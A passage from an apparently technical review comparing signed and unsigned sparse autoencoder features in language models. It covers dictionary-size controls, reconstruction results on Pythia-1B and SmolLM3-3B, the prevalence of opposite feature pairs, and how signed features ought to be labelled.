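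A better encoder can matter more than the sign. Nelson and colleagues combined AbsTopK with an encoder that refines its values in five steps and a penalty that keeps features distinct when they are active together. The error on Pythia-160M fell to 0.148, below TopK's 0.166. They did not train an unsigned model with the same encoder, so the improvement is only weak evidence about signed features.

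### Allowing for dictionary size

An unsigned dictionary of 2m features can match any signed dictionary of m features. Each signed feature with encoder value u and direction d is replaced by two unsigned features, one with value u and direction d and the other with value −u and direction −d. TopK then selects the same k magnitudes as AbsTopK and produces the same reconstruction. If a signed dictionary does better at equal size, it may be only because it has up to twice as many directions.

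How much smaller a signed dictionary can be depends on how many features have opposites. If a share p of N features belongs to exactly opposite pairs, the signed version needs

N × (1 − p/2)

features. With 10,000 features, this is 5,000 if all of them are paired but 9,500 if only a tenth are.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, controlled for this. Their signed autoencoder has an upper and a lower threshold, outputs zero between them, and computes a feature's size separately from whether it activates. On synthetic data with 128 signed directions, 128 signed features had almost the same error as 256 unsigned ones (0.009963 against 0.009956), while 128 unsigned features had an error of 0.012981.

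They then compared 16,384 signed features with 16,384 and 32,768 unsigned ones on two language models, with about 64 features active per token. The table shows how much more variance the signed version explained, in percentage points.

| Values rewritten | Against equal size | Against double size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, neuron layer output | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.8 | −0.8 |
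| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| SmolLM3-3B, neuron layer output | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Signed features helped with the output of neuron layers, did slightly worse with attention and made almost no difference in the residual stream. A signed dictionary matched an unsigned one twice its size, but much of the improvement may come from keeping features alive rather than from finding real opposites. On Pythia-1B's neuron layer, about 74 per cent of the larger dictionary's 32,768 unsigned features were dead, which left about 8,600 in use. The smaller unsigned dictionary also had about 8,600 in use, so doubling its size added almost nothing. Nearly all the signed features were in use.

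With 32,768 features on the same neuron layer, AbsTopK explained 66.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 71.1 for the unsigned autoencoder and 74.1 for the signed one with two thresholds. AbsTopK had no dead features, so keeping features alive doesn't guarantee a better reconstruction either. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, because the three autoencoders also choose active features differently and AbsTopK has a different kind of encoder.

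### How common opposite pairs are

If signed directions were common in language models, ordinary autoencoders should learn many pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found such pairs in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, mainly among features that are active unusually often. Most features active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a nearly opposite partner, but rarely active features were much less likely to have one.

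*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows theoretically that when the data vary along only one direction, the best unsigned autoencoder uses one feature if that direction is rarely active and an opposite pair if it is often active. These pairs disappear when the autoencoder selects by magnitude. Since most features are meant to be rarely active, signed features could save little for most of the dictionary.

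Counting opposite pairs can still miss a signed quantity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct a single signed direction v perfectly. For example, two features can point 60 degrees to either side of v. When each takes the value 3, their sideways parts cancel and they produce 3v. Two more features pointing the other way produce −3v. The top-activating inputs of these four features would show when the quantity is positive or negative, but the features' directions would be misleading because none of them points along v.

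### Opposites and unrelated concepts

Two features that point in opposite directions may not have opposite meanings. Sun and colleagues describe such a pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one text, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the two seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. The researchers strengthened one feature or the other while Gemma wrote a continuation, and asked a language model which feature's examples the result resembled. The answer was unclear in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. The features may therefore track the current topic rather than have fixed meanings.

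A signed feature can also combine concepts that merely seldom occur together. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two concepts' directions, which is −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the concepts never occur together, are equally common and c is zero or less, Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single axis for both loses a share

(1 + c) / 2

of their squared length. An exact pair of opposites loses nothing, and a pair with c = −0.8 loses 10 per cent. Perpendicular concepts, such as snow and jazz might be, lose half. This discourages unrelated combinations, but an autoencoder with too few features may still accept the loss.

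To see how often this happens, Wieciech and colleagues gave two language models text from both ends of 150 signed features, without telling them which method had produced the features. The models reached a consensus in 135 cases and found a clear opposition in only 2 of them. They called 64 per cent unrelated, about the same as for randomly paired features (65 per cent), AbsTopK features (59 per cent) and nearly opposite pairs from an unsigned autoencoder (63 per cent). One of the few real contrasts was between concrete, countable plural nouns and abstract ones.

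The judges may have missed some oppositions, since their agreement was only moderate and both could at least partly interpret both ends of only 36 per cent of the signed features. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most signed features resemble the man–woman example.

A signed feature can work as a two-way control even if its two ends have no obvious connection in meaning. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a signed feature up and then down, the changes in next-token probabilities were close to opposite, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 means exact opposites. Random directions scored below zero, which means that pushing either way had partly similar effects.

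A single label is risky for a signed feature because its two ends can represent different concepts. If a feature is positive for snow and negative for jazz, reducing it from 3 to 0 removes snow, but reducing it further to −3 adds jazz. Averaging can also hide both concepts. A text with the values 3 and −3 averages zero, as if it contained neither, while two unsigned features would each average 1.5. A signed feature therefore needs top and bottom examples with a separate label for each end, and values from the two ends shouldn't be averaged. For an unsigned feature, the top examples are enough to start with, but it is worth checking whether another feature points the opposite way.
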